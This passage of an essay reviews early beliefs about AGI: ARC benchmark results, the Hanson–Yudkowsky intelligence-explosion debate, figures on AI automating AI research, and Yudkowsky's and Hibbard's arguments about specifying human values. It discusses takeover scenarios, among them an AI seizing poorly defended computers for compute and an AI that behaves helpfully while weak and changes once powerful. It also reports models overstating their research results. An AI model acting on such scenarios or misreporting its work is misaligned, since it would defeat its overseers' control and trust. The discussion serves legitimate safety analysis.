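Smaller models were still failing at the games in the autumn. On the second version of the grid puzzles, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 61.3%, but ARC Prize's *Results* lists their scores on the games as 5.8% and 2.8%. The harness may explain part of that gap, but a model can evidently do well on one kind of unfamiliar puzzle and very poorly on another.

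ARC Prize does not call GPT-6 Astra an AGI. The games in its test have fixed rules and a definite way to win, and the world outside them often has neither. ARC Prize plans to release a fourth version of the test in early 2027, which will measure whether machines can come up with new ideas.

### How the failures compare with MYCIN's

Trained models are much easier to extend than the expert systems that McCarthy called brittle. A user can give a language model a new task by describing it in a sentence or showing a few examples. If the model fails, the next one may succeed without anyone writing a fix for that case. Leading models' scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games rose from under 1% to nearly 100% in six months.

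Trained systems can still fail to notice when a case is beyond their abilities. A model that has settled on a wrong theory of a game keeps playing, much as MYCIN went ahead and recommended a treatment for cholera. Mazeika and colleagues found that automatic judges were not good enough to inspect the agents' work in the freelance projects, so trained people had to do it.

The newer failures are in some ways harder to manage. A doctor knew what MYCIN was for and could be suspicious of its advice about anything else. Nobody can say as clearly which tasks to trust a model with when it proves an open conjecture and then gets stuck in a puzzle game. Engineers could also read MYCIN's rules to see why it went wrong on cholera. They can't get a comparable explanation from a network's weights, though ARC Prize did learn something from the models' written reasoning.

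The failures also have different causes. An expert system failed because its builders had left something out, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol failed at many games because of how the surrounding software handled its memory. It solved some of them once the memory handling changed. A poor score in one setup may be weak evidence of what a model can do in another.

### What the sceptics say now

In a 2023 podcast interview, Hofstadter said that language models had shaken some of his most basic beliefs and that he feared machines would soon eclipse people. He had been right that a program could pass Levesque's test without solving the problem of understanding, but he had not expected machines to advance so quickly.

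Chollet had doubted that larger language models could adapt to new problems. After o3's result he wrote that "all intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated". He kept designing tests that current models could not pass, and by his own argument later systems should eventually pass them. At the launch of ARC-AGI-3 he said that anyone who thinks AGI is possible should expect an AGI to solve the test's games, since ordinary people can.

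The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who helped write the history of the Winograd test, has conceded less. Unlike Dreyfus, he does not object to digital machines as such, but he has argued for years that neural networks need symbolic models of the world, in which explicit symbols stand for objects and rules. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), he called the system impressive and said its success vindicated him, because it had built such symbolic models while playing. He still expected many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world, and said the key question was how robust the new ability was.

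The evidence supports part of Marcus's claim. GPT-6 Astra's notes on one game included "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which records the turn, the player's position and direction, and what the player is carrying. McCarthy would have recognised this as a formal description of a situation. But ARC Prize reports that the model made up the notation as it played. This suggests that symbols are useful for planning, but not that engineers have to build them in. Marcus complained that outsiders know little about how the system works.

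*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) tests symbolic methods more directly. Case and Danger wrote a program with no neural network that searches for short rules to explain the coloured grids. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, taking only 30 seconds per puzzle on an ordinary processor. That is far below the leading models, which score over 90% on ARC-AGI-2, but more than many people expected. Case and Danger would rather combine symbolic methods with neural networks than see the field return to purely symbolic AI.

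### Two beliefs, two results

The brittleness belief was only about hand-written systems, so the success of trained models does not refute it. Cyc's failure supports it, and machines became broad after engineers stopped writing their knowledge by hand. Even Case and Danger's program finds its own rules for each puzzle, though they gave it some general hints. Anyone who concluded from expert systems that all machines would stay narrow was making a further claim, which was wrong.

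The architecture belief held up much worse, at least in its strong form. GPT-3 gained a wide range of skills with a design almost identical to its predecessor's, and Gato used a standard transformer for text, pictures and robot control. Neither had anything like Yudkowsky's five levels, and his warning that generic tools are not general no longer held once people made the tools large enough and trained them on enough data.

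A weaker version of the claim still holds, because progress did require some new ideas. The transformer was one, and four years of larger models brought almost no progress on Chollet's first test until models learned to reason at length before answering. Better ways of keeping that reasoning helped further. But researchers could add these inventions one at a time to systems that already worked, and none required a theory of the mind. Of the early writers, Bostrom came closest to predicting this with his few learning rules, although he had doubted the one that contributed most.

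## Did the argument for a sudden jump in capability depend on these beliefs?

The belief that general intelligence needs a rare architectural insight made a sudden jump in AI's abilities easier to imagine, because whoever had the insight first could leave everyone else behind in a short time. Good's original argument did not clearly need this belief. He supposed only that someone would build a machine that was better than people at designing machines. Yudkowsky turned this argument into a more specific prediction, that one small project would overtake the rest of the world. His prediction relied much more on beliefs about how minds work.

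### The nuclear pile

Yudkowsky (2008) set out his case in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, which he drafted in 2006 as a chapter for a book on global catastrophes. The chapter relied on the idea behind seed AI, that a machine rewriting its own code could use each improvement to help find the next.

People often told him that AI research was too slow for this to be a worry. He replied that the speed of research is a poor guide to the speed of the AI that researchers eventually build, and he gave the first nuclear reactor as an example. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Nine years later, Enrico Fermi's team built the reactor by stacking uranium and graphite in a squash court at the University of Chicago.

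When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, and some of these split other atoms. Fermi calculated that k, the average number of further splits each split causes, would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers of the pile. On 2 December 1942 his team pulled out the last control rod in stages. After each of the earlier pulls, the radiation rose and then levelled off. The final pull raised k to 1.0006, and the radiation kept climbing.

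Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to an AI that improves itself. Here k is the average number of further improvements that each improvement makes possible. One improvement leads to k more in the next round, k² in the round after that, and so on. If k is below 1, the total is:

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k)

At k = 0.9994 the process dies out after about 1,667 improvements, but at k = 1.0006 the number of improvements grows without limit.

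| Rounds | Total improvements at k = 0.9994 | Total improvements at k = 1.0006 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 752 | 1,370 |
| 10,000 | 1,663 | about 670,000 |
| Endless | 1,667 | no limit |

Someone who watched only the first thousand rounds would see little difference between the two. Yudkowsky's point was that the physicists had added material slowly and steadily, yet the result changed completely once k passed 1.

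The calculation assumes that k stays constant, so that the ten-thousandth improvement is as likely to lead to another as the first was. If an AI finds the easiest improvements first, k will fall, and a drop of less than 0.1% would take it from 1.0006 to below 1. k could also rise, since a smarter system may notice more ways to improve. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, a later account on the website If Anyone Builds It, imagines such a rise in Fermi's reactor. If some unknown effect had pushed k from 1.0006 to 1.02 as the reaction grew stronger, his team could not have reacted in time.

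The formula also leaves out how long a round takes. At k = 1.0006, the number of improvements per round doubles about every 1,156 rounds. That doubling takes about 19 minutes if a round lasts one second, because a program is editing its own code, but about 96 years if a round lasts a month, because each improvement requires training a new model.

Fermi could calculate k before he finished the pile, but nobody had a value for AI, and Yudkowsky did not claim to have one. During his debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he repeated the story in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, but also said that no mathematics could predict the course of a self-improving AI. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) still listed the returns from this kind of reinvestment among the open questions. The pile shows that a sudden jump is possible, but gives no reason to think k would be above 1 for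 an AI.

### From the village idiot to Einstein

Yudkowsky also argued in the 2008 chapter that an AI might appear to jump in intelligence even if its progress were steady. People tend to picture a scale of intelligence with a "village idiot" at one end and Einstein at the other, but the two would be almost in the same place on a scale that included mice and every possible machine. An AI could therefore pass mice and chimpanzees while everyone still thought it was dumb, because it could not speak fluently or write a scientific paper. It might then cross the small gap from below the village idiot to above Einstein in about a month. Yudkowsky did not think this exact scenario was plausible, because he did not expect steady progress, but he used it to explain why people might get no warning.

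The prediction that the jump would come without warning depended on the belief that fluent language would come last. If machines become fluent only when they are almost at human level, the public will see nothing impressive until then. Language models became fluent long before that point, so people had years to notice them.

Crossing the gap also took longer than a month. The blogger Scott Alexander illustrated a sudden jump with a machine that is as smart as a cow on 1 January and has proved the Riemann hypothesis by 1 February. GPT-3 appeared in 2020, and Levent Alpöge proved the hypothesis with Claude more than six years later, in November 2026. In 2025 Yudkowsky accepted that he had underestimated the distance between the village idiot and Einstein, but said it was still less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, or about five years.

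One defence of the original picture is that language models reached an ordinary human level quickly and then slowed down because they learned from human writing, most of which is by people of ordinary ability. On this view, a machine that learned in some other way might not slow down there. That may be true, but nobody has built such a machine to test it. The original picture also assumes a single scale of intelligence, and the abilities of a model like GPT-5.6 Sol are so uneven that it is hard to say when it passed the "village idiot" point on that scale.

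### One project or the whole economy?

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the intelligence explosion on their shared blog in late 2008 and before an audience at Jane Street, a trading firm, in 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects both exchanges. Yudkowsky expected an AI to become far smarter than anything else on Earth within weeks or hours, an event he called "foom". He pictured a small team with "a brain in a box in a basement".

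Most critics objected to the speed of the predicted jump, but Hanson objected mainly to the idea that one small project could make it alone. He thought the growth rate of the world economy might rise a hundredfold or more at some point in the next century, and he expected many firms to share in this, as they had in the Industrial Revolution. He also told an audience in 2011 that Yudkowsky might be right, and that he was glad someone was working on the possibility.

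This came from a disagreement about what makes a mind capable. Hanson thought it was mostly content, meaning a huge number of small, separate pieces of knowledge and skill. He compared a mind to New York, which works well because of thousands of details that nobody fully understands, so few people would leave it for a better-planned city in the desert. Yudkowsky thought a mind was more like a car, whose design explains what it can do. He guessed that researchers needed about ten more insights, each as important as the mathematical theory of cause and effect that Judea Pearl had helped develop.

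Hanson tried to work out how much such insights could achieve. Suppose a project finds twenty of them, each of which doubles the AI's effectiveness and so helps it find the next. Together they multiply its effectiveness by 2²⁰, or about a million. Hanson said this was nowhere near enough to take over the world. He measured power by total capacity to get things done and treated the world as roughly 10¹⁰ people, so a machine that starts out as capable as one person would need about 33 doublings to match everyone else, and Hanson expected it to start lower.

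Yudkowsky did not accept that minds add up like this. He wrote that four chimpanzees are not equal to one human, and that a thousand scientists who talk to each other cannot do what one mind could do after reading all their papers. If he was right, a modest gain in quality might matter more than an enormous number of ordinary minds. Neither of them had a way to measure how many ordinary minds would match a given gain in quality.

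They also drew different lessons from history. Yudkowsky pointed out that humans and chimpanzees share about 95% of their DNA and have nearly the same brain areas, which suggested to him that a few changes in design could have vast effects. Hanson thought the crucial change was that language let people pass on and accumulate what they learned. He added that farming and industry had spread by copying, so the first to adopt them gained only a modest advantage.

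Hanson's favourite test case was Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer who planned in 1962 to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Then Engelbart lost most of his funding, and other people turned his ideas into products. Yudkowsky thought the feedback was too weak, because better tools did not rewrite the brains of the people using them.

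### Cyc, sharing and computing power

The two men disagreed in the same way about Cyc, Lenat's hand-written store of common sense. Hanson found it plausible, as Lenat argued, that machines learned slowly because they knew so little. Even if another design worked better, he expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's knowledge. Yudkowsky called almost all of it "fake knowledge" and suggested replacing every English name in a program with a random symbol to see what the program could still do. He argued that Deep Blue would play chess as well as before, but Cyc would have almost nothing left. Hanson answered that people could not hold a conversation either if someone replaced all their words with random symbols.

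Yudkowsky was right about Cyc, since no leading AI system now depends on its facts, but his test was a poor one. A language model also receives words as arbitrary numbers and has to learn what it can from the patterns in which they occur. The patterns in hundreds of billions of words turned out to be enough for translation and trivia, so meaningless labels were not why Cyc failed.

A more important question for the intelligence explosion was whether AI projects could share their progress. If they could not, a project that pulled ahead would stay ahead. Yudkowsky noted that the AI programs of 2008 had such different designs that they could exchange almost nothing they had learned. Even two copies of one program would end up with thoughts "written in a different language" if each formed its own concept of an apple. Hanson replied that new technologies usually start in many forms and then converge,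 as cars did after early experiments with steam. He expected developers to adopt common standards and build on each other's work once AI became a business.

Yudkowsky guessed that a mind roughly as capable as a person's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even from 1996, though he admitted he had "no real numbers behind it". If he was right, there was already more than enough computing power for a jump, and only the right program was missing. Hanson wrote in 2011 that most successes in AI came when cheaper hardware let people apply old methods more vigorously.

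The audience at the 2011 Jane Street debate voted before and after it on whether the first to have an intelligence explosion would control much more of the world than the pioneers of farming and industry had. Support fell from 45 votes to 32 and opposition fell from 40 to 33, because many people became undecided.

### Scoring the debate

In 2023 a LessWrong contributor scored the debate by asking, for each disagreement, which man's readers would have been more surprised by the following fifteen years.

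| Question | Who came closer | Objection or complication |
|---|---|---|
| Was Cyc a promising route to AI? | Yudkowsky | Cyc still has customers, who value conclusions they can check |
| Would AI arrive before computer copies of scanned human brains? | Yudkowsky | Both men were very unsure about dates |
| Can AIs easily share what they have learned? | Hanson | Developers train most large models from scratch, and merging two usually works only if they are closely related |
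| Do improvements to one AI help others? | Hanson | Yudkowsky was mainly discussing changes that an AI makes to itself |
| Is computing power as important as algorithms? | Hanson | Running a trained model takes far less power than training it |
| Does an AI need the knowledge that people have built up? | Unclear | AlphaGo Zero mastered the board game Go in 2017 without human games, but language models learn from human writing |
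| Can a simple design work across many fields? | Unclear | Yudkowsky expected breadth but did not clearly predict a simple design |
| Does progress come from a few big insights? | Unclear, perhaps Hanson | The transformer was a simple idea with a large effect |

The overall verdict was that Hanson had done slightly better. Some readers thought this was too generous, because his view did not predict deep learning either. In 2008 he wrote that getting human-level intelligence by "just feeding raw data into the right math-inspired architecture is pure fantasy", but this roughly describes how OpenAI trained GPT-3.

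In a comment on the same post, however, Hanson told Yudkowsky that an AI would have to "inherit big chunks of the vast human content heritage". Language models do this when they train on books and web pages, so Hanson was right that an AI would need a great deal of human knowledge, though wrong about how it would get it. Yudkowsky was right that a system able to do one skilled job could probably learn many others. He had compared a machine with human skill in a single field to a world economy that could make toasters but not light bulbs. But he was wrong to think that this breadth would require deep insights into intelligence.

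The answer on computing power is also less clear than the table suggests. From 2012 to 2020, the computing power used in the largest training runs doubled about every six months, an increase of roughly 65,000 times. Anyone who took Yudkowsky's desktop estimate seriously would have found this very surprising. But one objection is that research mattered more than chips. If researchers in 2008 had been given modern papers without modern chips, they would have known what to build and might have got a long way by buying more of the hardware they had, whereas with only the chips they would still have had to invent the transformer.

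The evidence so far favours Hanson on the question that most divided him and Yudkowsky. Three companies took turns at the top of the leading tests in the autumn of 2026, often within weeks of one another. In 2008 Yudkowsky said it would count against his view "to some degree" if researchers, rather than the AI itself, pushed a system smoothly up to average human ability. He thought this unlikely, but something close to it has happened. He ruled out the possibility that researchers would keep pushing the system smoothly past the level of a very smart human without setting off an intelligence explosion. That has not yet been fully tested, because today's models are far above that level at some tasks and well below it at others.

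### AI that does AI research

More recent evidence on algorithms partly favours Yudkowsky. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms had contributed most of the recent growth in what models can do. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and outsiders usually guessed too high. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³, so these models used at most about 300 times as much computing power.

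But this does not revive the idea that a small project in a basement could make the jump. Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers find better algorithms largely by running experiments, and a company with more chips can run more of them. Kaplan's figures also don't show whether the progress came from a few deep ideas, as Yudkowsky expected, or from many small ones, as Hanson expected.

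The more direct question for any kind of intelligence explosion is how much AI research AI can do itself. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) gives figures for research tasks that staff handed to AI agents and that would take a person two to four hours. The agents finished an estimated 23% of these without help in March 2026 and 46% in October. They did better at monitoring training runs (79%) than at writing the code that serves models to users (25%).

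A simple calculation shows what such numbers could mean for the speed of research. Suppose AI does a share *s* of all the work instantly and people do the rest at their usual pace. Research then goes 1/(1 − s) times as fast:

| Share of the work AI does | Speed of research |
|---|---|
| 23% | 1.3 times |
| 46% | 1.9 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

OpenAI's percentages are not shares of all its research, since people choose what to hand over and the figures leave out longer projects, so the real gain in speed is probably smaller than the first two rows suggest. But the table shows how a steady rise in automation could produce a sharp rise in speed near the end, even if nobody has a new insight into intelligence. It also shows how waiting for experiments could prevent this. If the wait takes up a fifth of the time and AI cannot shorten it, research will never go more than five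 times as fast.

Coming up with ideas may be the hardest part of AI research to automate. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, asked two models to invent a training method and compared the results with a good method that people had recently found and the models had never seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol's method delivered 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5's delivered 2%. Both models overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they had already seen the human method and still did not fully match it.

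This is good evidence that those two models could not have driven an explosion by themselves, but weaker evidence about their successors, because OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on shorter tasks in seven months. AI now contributes to the next round of improvements, but people still contribute much of what is needed, and nobody has shown that the pile's k would stay above 1 without them.

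### Which version needed the architecture belief?

The version of the argument in which a small team in a basement overtakes the world did depend on these beliefs. That could happen only if a few ideas matter more than everyone else's data, chips and engineers combined, and if rivals can't quickly copy those ideas. Since 2012 the leading systems have come from companies with a lot of hardware, and their rivals have usually caught up within months.

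Yudkowsky described one route to a local jump that relied less on insight. A slowly improving AI might break into poorly defended computers across the internet and gain ten thousand times as much computing power. He guessed this might make its progress only ten times faster, but thought that could be enough to push it past the critical point. Such a gain would be harder for an AI that already fills some of the world's largest data centres. Yudkowsky considered that case in 2013 and found it difficult to analyse, because he expected AI to be mostly about algorithms.

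The broader version of the argument requires only that AI speed up AI research by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding improvements. It applies equally to trained networks and hand-designed minds, and it allows many companies to advance together. The practical advice has changed considerably as a result. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends, among other things, spreading data centres and key parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries. This would not help against a lone inventor, but it makes sense if an intelligence explosion would need a vast number of chips.

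Hanson accepted that worldwide growth could become extremely fast, so he and Yudkowsky were closer on the broader version than their debate suggests. They still disagreed about whether people would be safe. Hanson thought that law and property rights would protect people, since the machines would need the same institutions to keep the peace among themselves. Yudkowsky replied that it was much easier to argue that AIs would keep up with each other than that humans would keep up with AIs. He thought that unless the machines valued human life for its own sake, they would easily agree on new rules that left people out.

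## Why did early writers think human values could not be put into a machine?

Yudkowsky told Hanson that people are safe only around machines that value human life for its own sake. If so, somebody has to give the machines that value. Yudkowsky thought this would be extremely hard, and his best-known argument for that view is a story about a fire.

### The Outcome Pump

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky imagines a mindless device called the Outcome Pump. It contains a tiny time machine that keeps resetting time until a chosen outcome happens, so a user who sets it for heads and flips a coin will see heads.

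The pump can also favour some outcomes over others by giving each its own chance of causing a reset. The chance of ending up with a particular outcome is then proportional to:

(how likely it was anyway) × (1 − its reset probability)

If heads has a reset probability of 99% and tails 1%, the odds on a fair coin go from 1:1 to 99:1 in favour of tails.

Suppose your elderly mother is trapped in a burning building and you can't go in because you use a wheelchair. The pump doesn't understand English, but its scanner can match a photograph. You hold up her picture, select her whole body, and set the reset probability to fall as she gets further from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air, away from the centre.

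Yudkowsky gives no figures for the fire, but invented ones show why this happens. Suppose a firefighter had a 10% chance of carrying her out, which would leave her near the building, and this outcome avoids a reset one time in a billion. The explosion had only a 1 in 100,000 chance, but it throws her much further and avoids a reset one time in a hundred. With the resets, the explosion becomes a thousand times as likely as the rescue.

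The pump also has a Regret Button, and it is set so that pressing the button almost certainly causes a reset. As you reach for the button, a burning beam falls and crushes you. This outcome satisfies the pump's settings because you never pressed the button.

You could add conditions, but each leaves something out:

| What you ask for | What can still happen |
|---|---|
| She gets far from the centre of the building | An explosion throws her out |
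| The same, but the building must not explode | She falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck |
| She ends up outside the building's boundaries | The walls crumble, so the building no longer has boundaries |
| She gets out alive | She has terrible burns |
| She gets out alive and unhurt | She ends up on a desert island, away from everyone she knows |

Even a complete list of what you want for her would not be enough, because you also care about what harm the rescue does to others. You would probably accept the death of the family dog but not of a neighbour. Yudkowsky asks about harder cases, such as a convicted murderer who dies trying to save her.

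People overlook these gaps because they never consider plans they would find horrible. Yudkowsky compares this with the mistake of some biologists who predicted that animals would hold back from breeding if evolution favoured small groups. When experimenters selected for small groups in the laboratory, the result was cannibalism. The biologists had considered only solutions they would have chosen themselves.

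### What the story is supposed to prove

Yudkowsky concluded that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." By size he meant the length of the shortest complete description, the measure Legg and Hutter used for environments. A brain is finite, so some finite description would cover every judgement a person would make, but he thought it would be very long. A powerful device given a shorter goal won't supply the missing parts, and it may sacrifice anything the goal leaves out.

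This goes further than the orthogonality thesis, the claim that an intelligent machine could have any goal. *Complexity of value*, a reference article on the subject, points out that if good behaviour were as easy to define as making diamonds, programmers might have little trouble building a good machine, even though bad ones would also be possible.

The story makes a good case that short descriptions have gaps. It gives less reason to think the gaps will matter in practice, because the pump searches every possible future for the one with the highest score. A weaker device might never find the explosion. Yudkowsky allowed for this by exempting genies that "aren't very powerful or intelligent".

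The story also allows a wish to be short by referring to your judgement without describing it. One reader suggested setting the pump to keep resetting until you were satisfied with the result and typed in a long password. The reader admitted that the pump might rewire your brain so that you hated your mother, but thought a proper rescue was much more likely.

### Hibbard's plan for machines that love people

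Bill Hibbard, who worked on computer visualisation at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, had already proposed using people's reactions in this way. He expected intelligent machines within about a hundred years. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) began with the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which tell a robot not to harm people, to obey them, and to protect itself if the first two laws allow it. He objected that laws are always ambiguous, and worried about a "super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes".

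In *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design of Intelligent Machines* (2002), Hibbard added that somebody would have to judge the cases where laws for intelligent machines were unclear. If the machines did it, the laws would protect nobody, and if people did it, the number and difficulty of the cases would overwhelm them. He compared such laws to the rules of an expert system, which could not cover the real world either. He applied the brittleness belief to values, and he and Yudkowsky agreed on this point.

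Hibbard's alternative was to have machines learn what to value:

1. Train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language.
2. Build the result into a more powerful machine as its basic emotions, so that human happiness rewards it and unhappiness punishes it.
3. Let that machine learn to predict people's future happiness, health and wealth, and use the predictions as rewards too.

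He foresaw that a machine that maximised average happiness might learn to let unhappy people die, so he wanted it to care about each person separately, as a mother cares about each of her children. He also wanted it to have no basic desires on its own behalf. He hoped governments would require such emotions by law, as they require safety equipment in cars. He expected the first step, recognising happiness, to be easy.

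### The smiley-face objection

In 2006 Yudkowsky circulated a draft of the chapter that compared AI with Fermi's reactor. In it, he used Hibbard's plan as an example of technical failure, where code does not do what its programmers think it does. He asked whether a network trained to recognise smiling people would also respond to a tiny drawing of a smiley face. If so, a superintelligence that valued whatever the network classified as a smile might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces.

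He thought the plan would seem to work at first. While the machine is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people, so its programmers see that it is helpful and conclude that they have taught it the right value. Once it is powerful enough to make smiles in other ways, its behaviour changes, and by then it may be too clever for anyone to correct.

Hibbard objected, and he and Yudkowsky argued on several mailing lists that June. In an email reply to Hibbard, Yudkowsky (2006) explained that the book's editors had wanted him to quote particular people, and that Hibbard had published the idea in a journal. Yudkowsky would have liked to use Hutter's AIXI, which was mathematically exact, but it would have taken too long to explain.

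### The tank story

Yudkowsky's chapter illustrated the danger with a story about the US Army. Researchers take 100 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 100 of trees without tanks. They train a neural network on half of each set, and it classifies the other half perfectly. They give it to the Pentagon, which finds that it does no better than chance on new photographs. The tank pictures came from cloudy days and the others from sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

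Yudkowsky noted that the story might be apocryphal and that he had never found a first-hand report. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an online investigation that collects many versions, concludes that it probably never happened. In some versions the network has to distinguish American tanks from Russian ones. In others it relies on the angle of the shadows or how the film was developed. The story probably began when the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked at a conference in the 1960s whether a network might only be detecting brightness. The researchers had chosen their photographs in a way that ruled this out.

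A similar story is closer to the truth. In it, a network told wolves from dogs by the snow in the picture, but the network's makers had trained it badly on purpose to see whether people would notice. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* accepts that networks pick up misleading clues, but argues that the tank story exaggerates the problem and that a system pursuing the wrong goal is a bigger danger.

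Without the story, Yudkowsky had less evidence that such failures were common. His point about testing still holds, because a clue found throughout a collection of photographs will also be in the ones researchers set aside for testing.

### "Such obvious contradictory assumptions"

Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, complained that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning with one algorithm, a simple type of neural network. Reinforcement learning means learning from rewards and punishments, whatever kind of program does the learning. In an email of 15 June 2006, Hibbard counted evolution as an example, with survival as the reward for some mutations, and science as another, with successful predictions as the reward for some theories. He thought the human brain also worked this way, by methods nobody yet knew. The failure of one primitive network was therefore not evidence of what a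 superintelligence built on reinforcement learning would do.

He also thought the smiley-face scenario contradicted itself, because it required a machine clever enough to take over the galaxy but too stupid to tell a drawing from a human face.

Yudkowsky answered that any machine, however stupid, can detect that the two images differ. Hibbard's plan also needed the machine to sort them into smiles and non-smiles as a person would, and no picture carries a label showing which category it belongs to. A network the size of a galaxy, trained on the same tank photographs, could also have learned to sort them by weather, which would be a mistake only because its makers wanted to detect tanks.

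Yudkowsky, in *Magical Categories* (2008), supported this by counting. A picture made of four squares, each black or white, has 2⁴ = 16 possible versions. A category includes or excludes each of them, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible categories. If a teacher labels ten of the pictures, each of the other six could still be in or out, so 2⁶ = 64 categories fit the labels. Yudkowsky's own example was a black-and-white picture 256 squares wide and 256 high. There are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ such pictures, and the number of possible categories is 2 raised to that number. Each labelled picture halves the number of categories that still fit, but a vast number would remain after any number of examples that people could realistically collect.

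More than one category can fit a learner's examples, so the learner needs a built-in preference among them, which researchers call an inductive bias. Suppose a learner is given three smiling people as examples of smiles, and frowns, cats, a boat and a car as examples of other things. It must then classify a microscopic smiley face. A category that includes the smiley face fits the examples as well as one that excludes it, so the learner's bias determines whether it classifies the face as a smile.

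Yudkowsky thought people fail to notice how hard it is to teach a machine a category by example because they rely heavily on their own values to sort the examples. A smiley face seems an obviously wrong example to Hibbard because he knows what he wants his machine to do. But someone sorting paintings might say that the *Mona Lisa* is smiling, although she is only paint. New technology also creates cases that earlier examples can't settle. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece would not help a machine judge the case of Terri Schiavo, a severely brain-damaged American whose relatives fought in court over whether to keep her alive.

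### Who had the better of the exchange?

The counting argument is correct, but it applies to every kind of learning, including kinds that work. LeNet-5 was trained on only a tiny fraction of the possible images of a 7, yet it could read cheques because its inductive bias suited handwriting. Nobody in 2008 could run the experiments needed to find out whether a learner's bias would suit human values as well.

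Hibbard had a reasonable answer to the charge that a machine would classify things wrongly. People agree about most cases, and almost everyone agrees that a microscopic smiley face is not a person. He argued that a machine rewarded for matching that consensus would learn to match it. By 2004 he had also replaced the fixed recogniser of his 2001 paper with a design in which one part of the machine kept learning what happiness was, rewarded when people agreed with it, while another part learned how to produce happiness. He said he would intervene if anyone tried to build a superintelligence from the 2001 paper, though he was not sure it would necessarily fail.

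Hibbard's answer worked less well against a second objection. Suppose a machine recognises smiles exactly as he does. According to *Magical Categories*, it would still please people only while that was the easiest way to get smiles. Afterwards it might fix people's faces into permanent smiles and make copies of them. The 2004 design could fail in a similar way. A machine rewarded when people agree with its idea of happiness could mass-produce things that resemble its programmers saying yes, and have them approve of hydrogen atoms, which are easy to make.

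In his emails, Hibbard added that the machine should count dead people as maximally unhappy, give unhappiness more weight than happiness, and learn what makes each person happy in the long run. The last condition improves on counting smiles. But the list looks a lot like the additions to the wish about the fire, and Yudkowsky dismissed it as rearranging deck chairs.

### "The AI is the code"

Hibbard found it absurd that a brilliant machine would pursue such a silly goal, since it would surely realise that its makers had meant something else. Yudkowsky replied that "the AI *is* the code", and that nobody hands it the code to check for mistakes and hand back.

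Suppose a programmer mistakenly makes a chess program score positions higher when it has lost its queen. The program will try to lose its queen, and a faster computer will make it better at doing so. The program has no separate understanding of the purpose of chess that could correct the mistake. The programmer could add code to check for such mistakes, but that code could contain mistakes too. In his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky imagined a machine that tries to do what its programmer meant, where "what I meant" is defined as whatever leaves the programmer most satisfied. A superintelligence might achieve this by altering the programmer's brain.

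People kept raising this objection. Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher, argued that a machine that could not tell human pleasure from putting everyone on a drip of the brain chemical dopamine would misunderstand too much else ever to become dangerous. In 2013 Rob Bensinger replied with the slogan "the genie knows, but doesn't care". He agreed that a superintelligence would understand what people wanted, and might even work out that its programmers would regret how they had designed it. But he argued that this knowledge would change its behaviour only if its goals already gave it a reason to act on what people wanted.

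Bensinger then considered the obvious remedy of telling the machine to find out what people really mean and do that. He objected that programmers have to write the goal of a seed AI, the simple first version, when it may still be too limited to understand such an instruction. By the time it has improved itself enough to understand, it is already pursuing whatever goal the programmers managed to write. They can't ask the superintelligence to help write the code it will grow from. He also suspected that teaching a machine the full meaning of "Be friendly!" would be at least as hard as programming friendliness directly.

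He expected people to learn how to build a good artificial programmer before a good artificial moral philosopher. Many more people were working on intelligence than on safety, and it is easier to check whether a program runs faster than whether a moral judgement is right.

### Which claims needed the old beliefs?

These writings make three claims that are easy to run together, and they depend on the beliefs about general intelligence to very different degrees.

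One reason they gave is that nobody can write human values down as a short set of rules. This may well be true however people build AI, but it is a danger mainly if programmers have to write the goal, as the written-goal belief supposes, and can't use ordinary language to do it. In the story of the fire, you shout "Get my mother out of the building!" for luck as you start the pump, which can't take instructions in English. A firefighter who heard the same words would fill in what they leave out. A machine could do the same if it understood language as well as the firefighter and acted on what people meant. That is why language models later led Matthew Barnett, a writer on AI, to reassess the argument.

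In 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to the story, saying that some people had misrepresented it as a claim that a superintelligence would fail to understand human values. He wrote that the story was about how much has to be built into a machine's goals. The text supports him on the first point, because the pump in the story has no mind and so is not evidence about what an intelligent machine can understand.

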